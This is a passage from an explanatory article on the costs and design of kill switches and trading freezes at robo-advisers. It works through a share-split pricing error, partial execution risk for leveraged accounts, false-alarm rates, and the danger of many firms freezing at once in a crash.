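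If nobody had explained the gap by noon, the firm would have moved accounts to the fallback portfolio under its plan. In this example, the fallback is a fixed mix with 60% in equities, so the switch would have needed hardly any trades. Clients would have taken more risk than either model recommended, so they need to have agreed to the fallback when they signed up.

Suppose the program sold the £400 million at prices averaging 1.5% below the opening. Waiting then cost clients up to £6 million, or £30 on an average account of £40,000. The faulty order would have looked like a good decision, because the firm could have sold an extra £1.2 billion at the opening and bought it back for £18 million less, before trading costs. If shares had risen 1.5% instead, the same error would have cost clients £18 million. The firm should judge the freeze by what the duty manager knew at 07:00 and should not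 reward or punish anyone for how share prices moved on Thursday.

Afterwards, the firm should do more than correct its handling of share splits. It should compare its two price sources every morning, which would have found the error before the network ran, and check dividends and exchange rates the same way.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping a trading program can leave a firm with positions it does not want. When Knight's router stopped, the firm held unwanted net positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, which caused its $460 million loss. For a robo-adviser that does not borrow, the result is usually milder, such as holding cash for a day because the program had sold shares but not yet bought bonds.

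A kill switch is more dangerous for an account that borrows and sells short. Suppose the account holds shares worth 140% of its value and shorts another 40%, and the program starts to halve both positions. If the switch stops the program after it has sold half the shares but before it has reduced the short position, the account is left 70% long and 40% short. Its net exposure is 30% instead of the intended 50%, and it can lose heavily if the shorted shares rise. The program should trade both positions together in small amounts, and staff should have a list of unfinished trades as soon as they press the switch.

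False alarms are unavoidable. If a serious fault occurs on one day in 1,000, and a trigger catches 90% of faults but also fires on 1% of normal days, the firm can expect about ten false alarms and one real fault in four years. That is tolerable if each alarm delays rebalancing by a couple of hours, but a kill switch that also blocks clients' withdrawals needs a much stricter trigger. A crash will bring more false alarms because sound orders become unusually large. The comparison rule works better here than a fixed limit in pounds because it also cuts equities when markets become volatile, and only the gap between the two models triggers an alarm.

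An override can also lock in a loss. In August 2007, some funds cut their positions just before prices recovered. The arrangement in the example reduces this danger by allowing managers only to hold the orders, release them or switch to the fallback, so a manager frightened by the market cannot pick a new equity share.

Holding orders can also be an expensive mistake. If the network's decision to sell £1.6 billion of shares had been correct, and prices had fallen another 10% during the freeze, the delay would have cost clients £160 million. Selling in error before a 10% rebound would have cost the same. The case for a freeze therefore depends on how likely a fault is once the alarm has sounded, and on a deadline that stops a pause of a few hours from lasting days. No published record is large enough to establish the probability of a fault, so each firm has to estimate it from its own tests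 and alarms.

The hardest objection is that many firms may stop at the same time. If every fixed-mix program froze in a crash, the market would lose their usual purchases of shares just when it needed buyers. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall has since warned that AI trading agents could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. But pausing forced sellers could calm a market. The Bank's November report cites market intelligence that hedge funds contributed to a rise in French government bond yields by cutting their borrowed positions.

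A single firm cannot know which effect will dominate. It can at least avoid triggers that depend only on the market, such as a 7% fall in a share index, because every firm with that trigger will stop at the same moment. Disagreement between a firm's own price sources, or between its two models, is less likely to occur at every firm at once, unless the firms share a supplier. Breeden notes that the Bank has run stress simulations in several rounds, in which firms learn what others have done and respond. The same method could test what happens when many robo-advisers freeze together.
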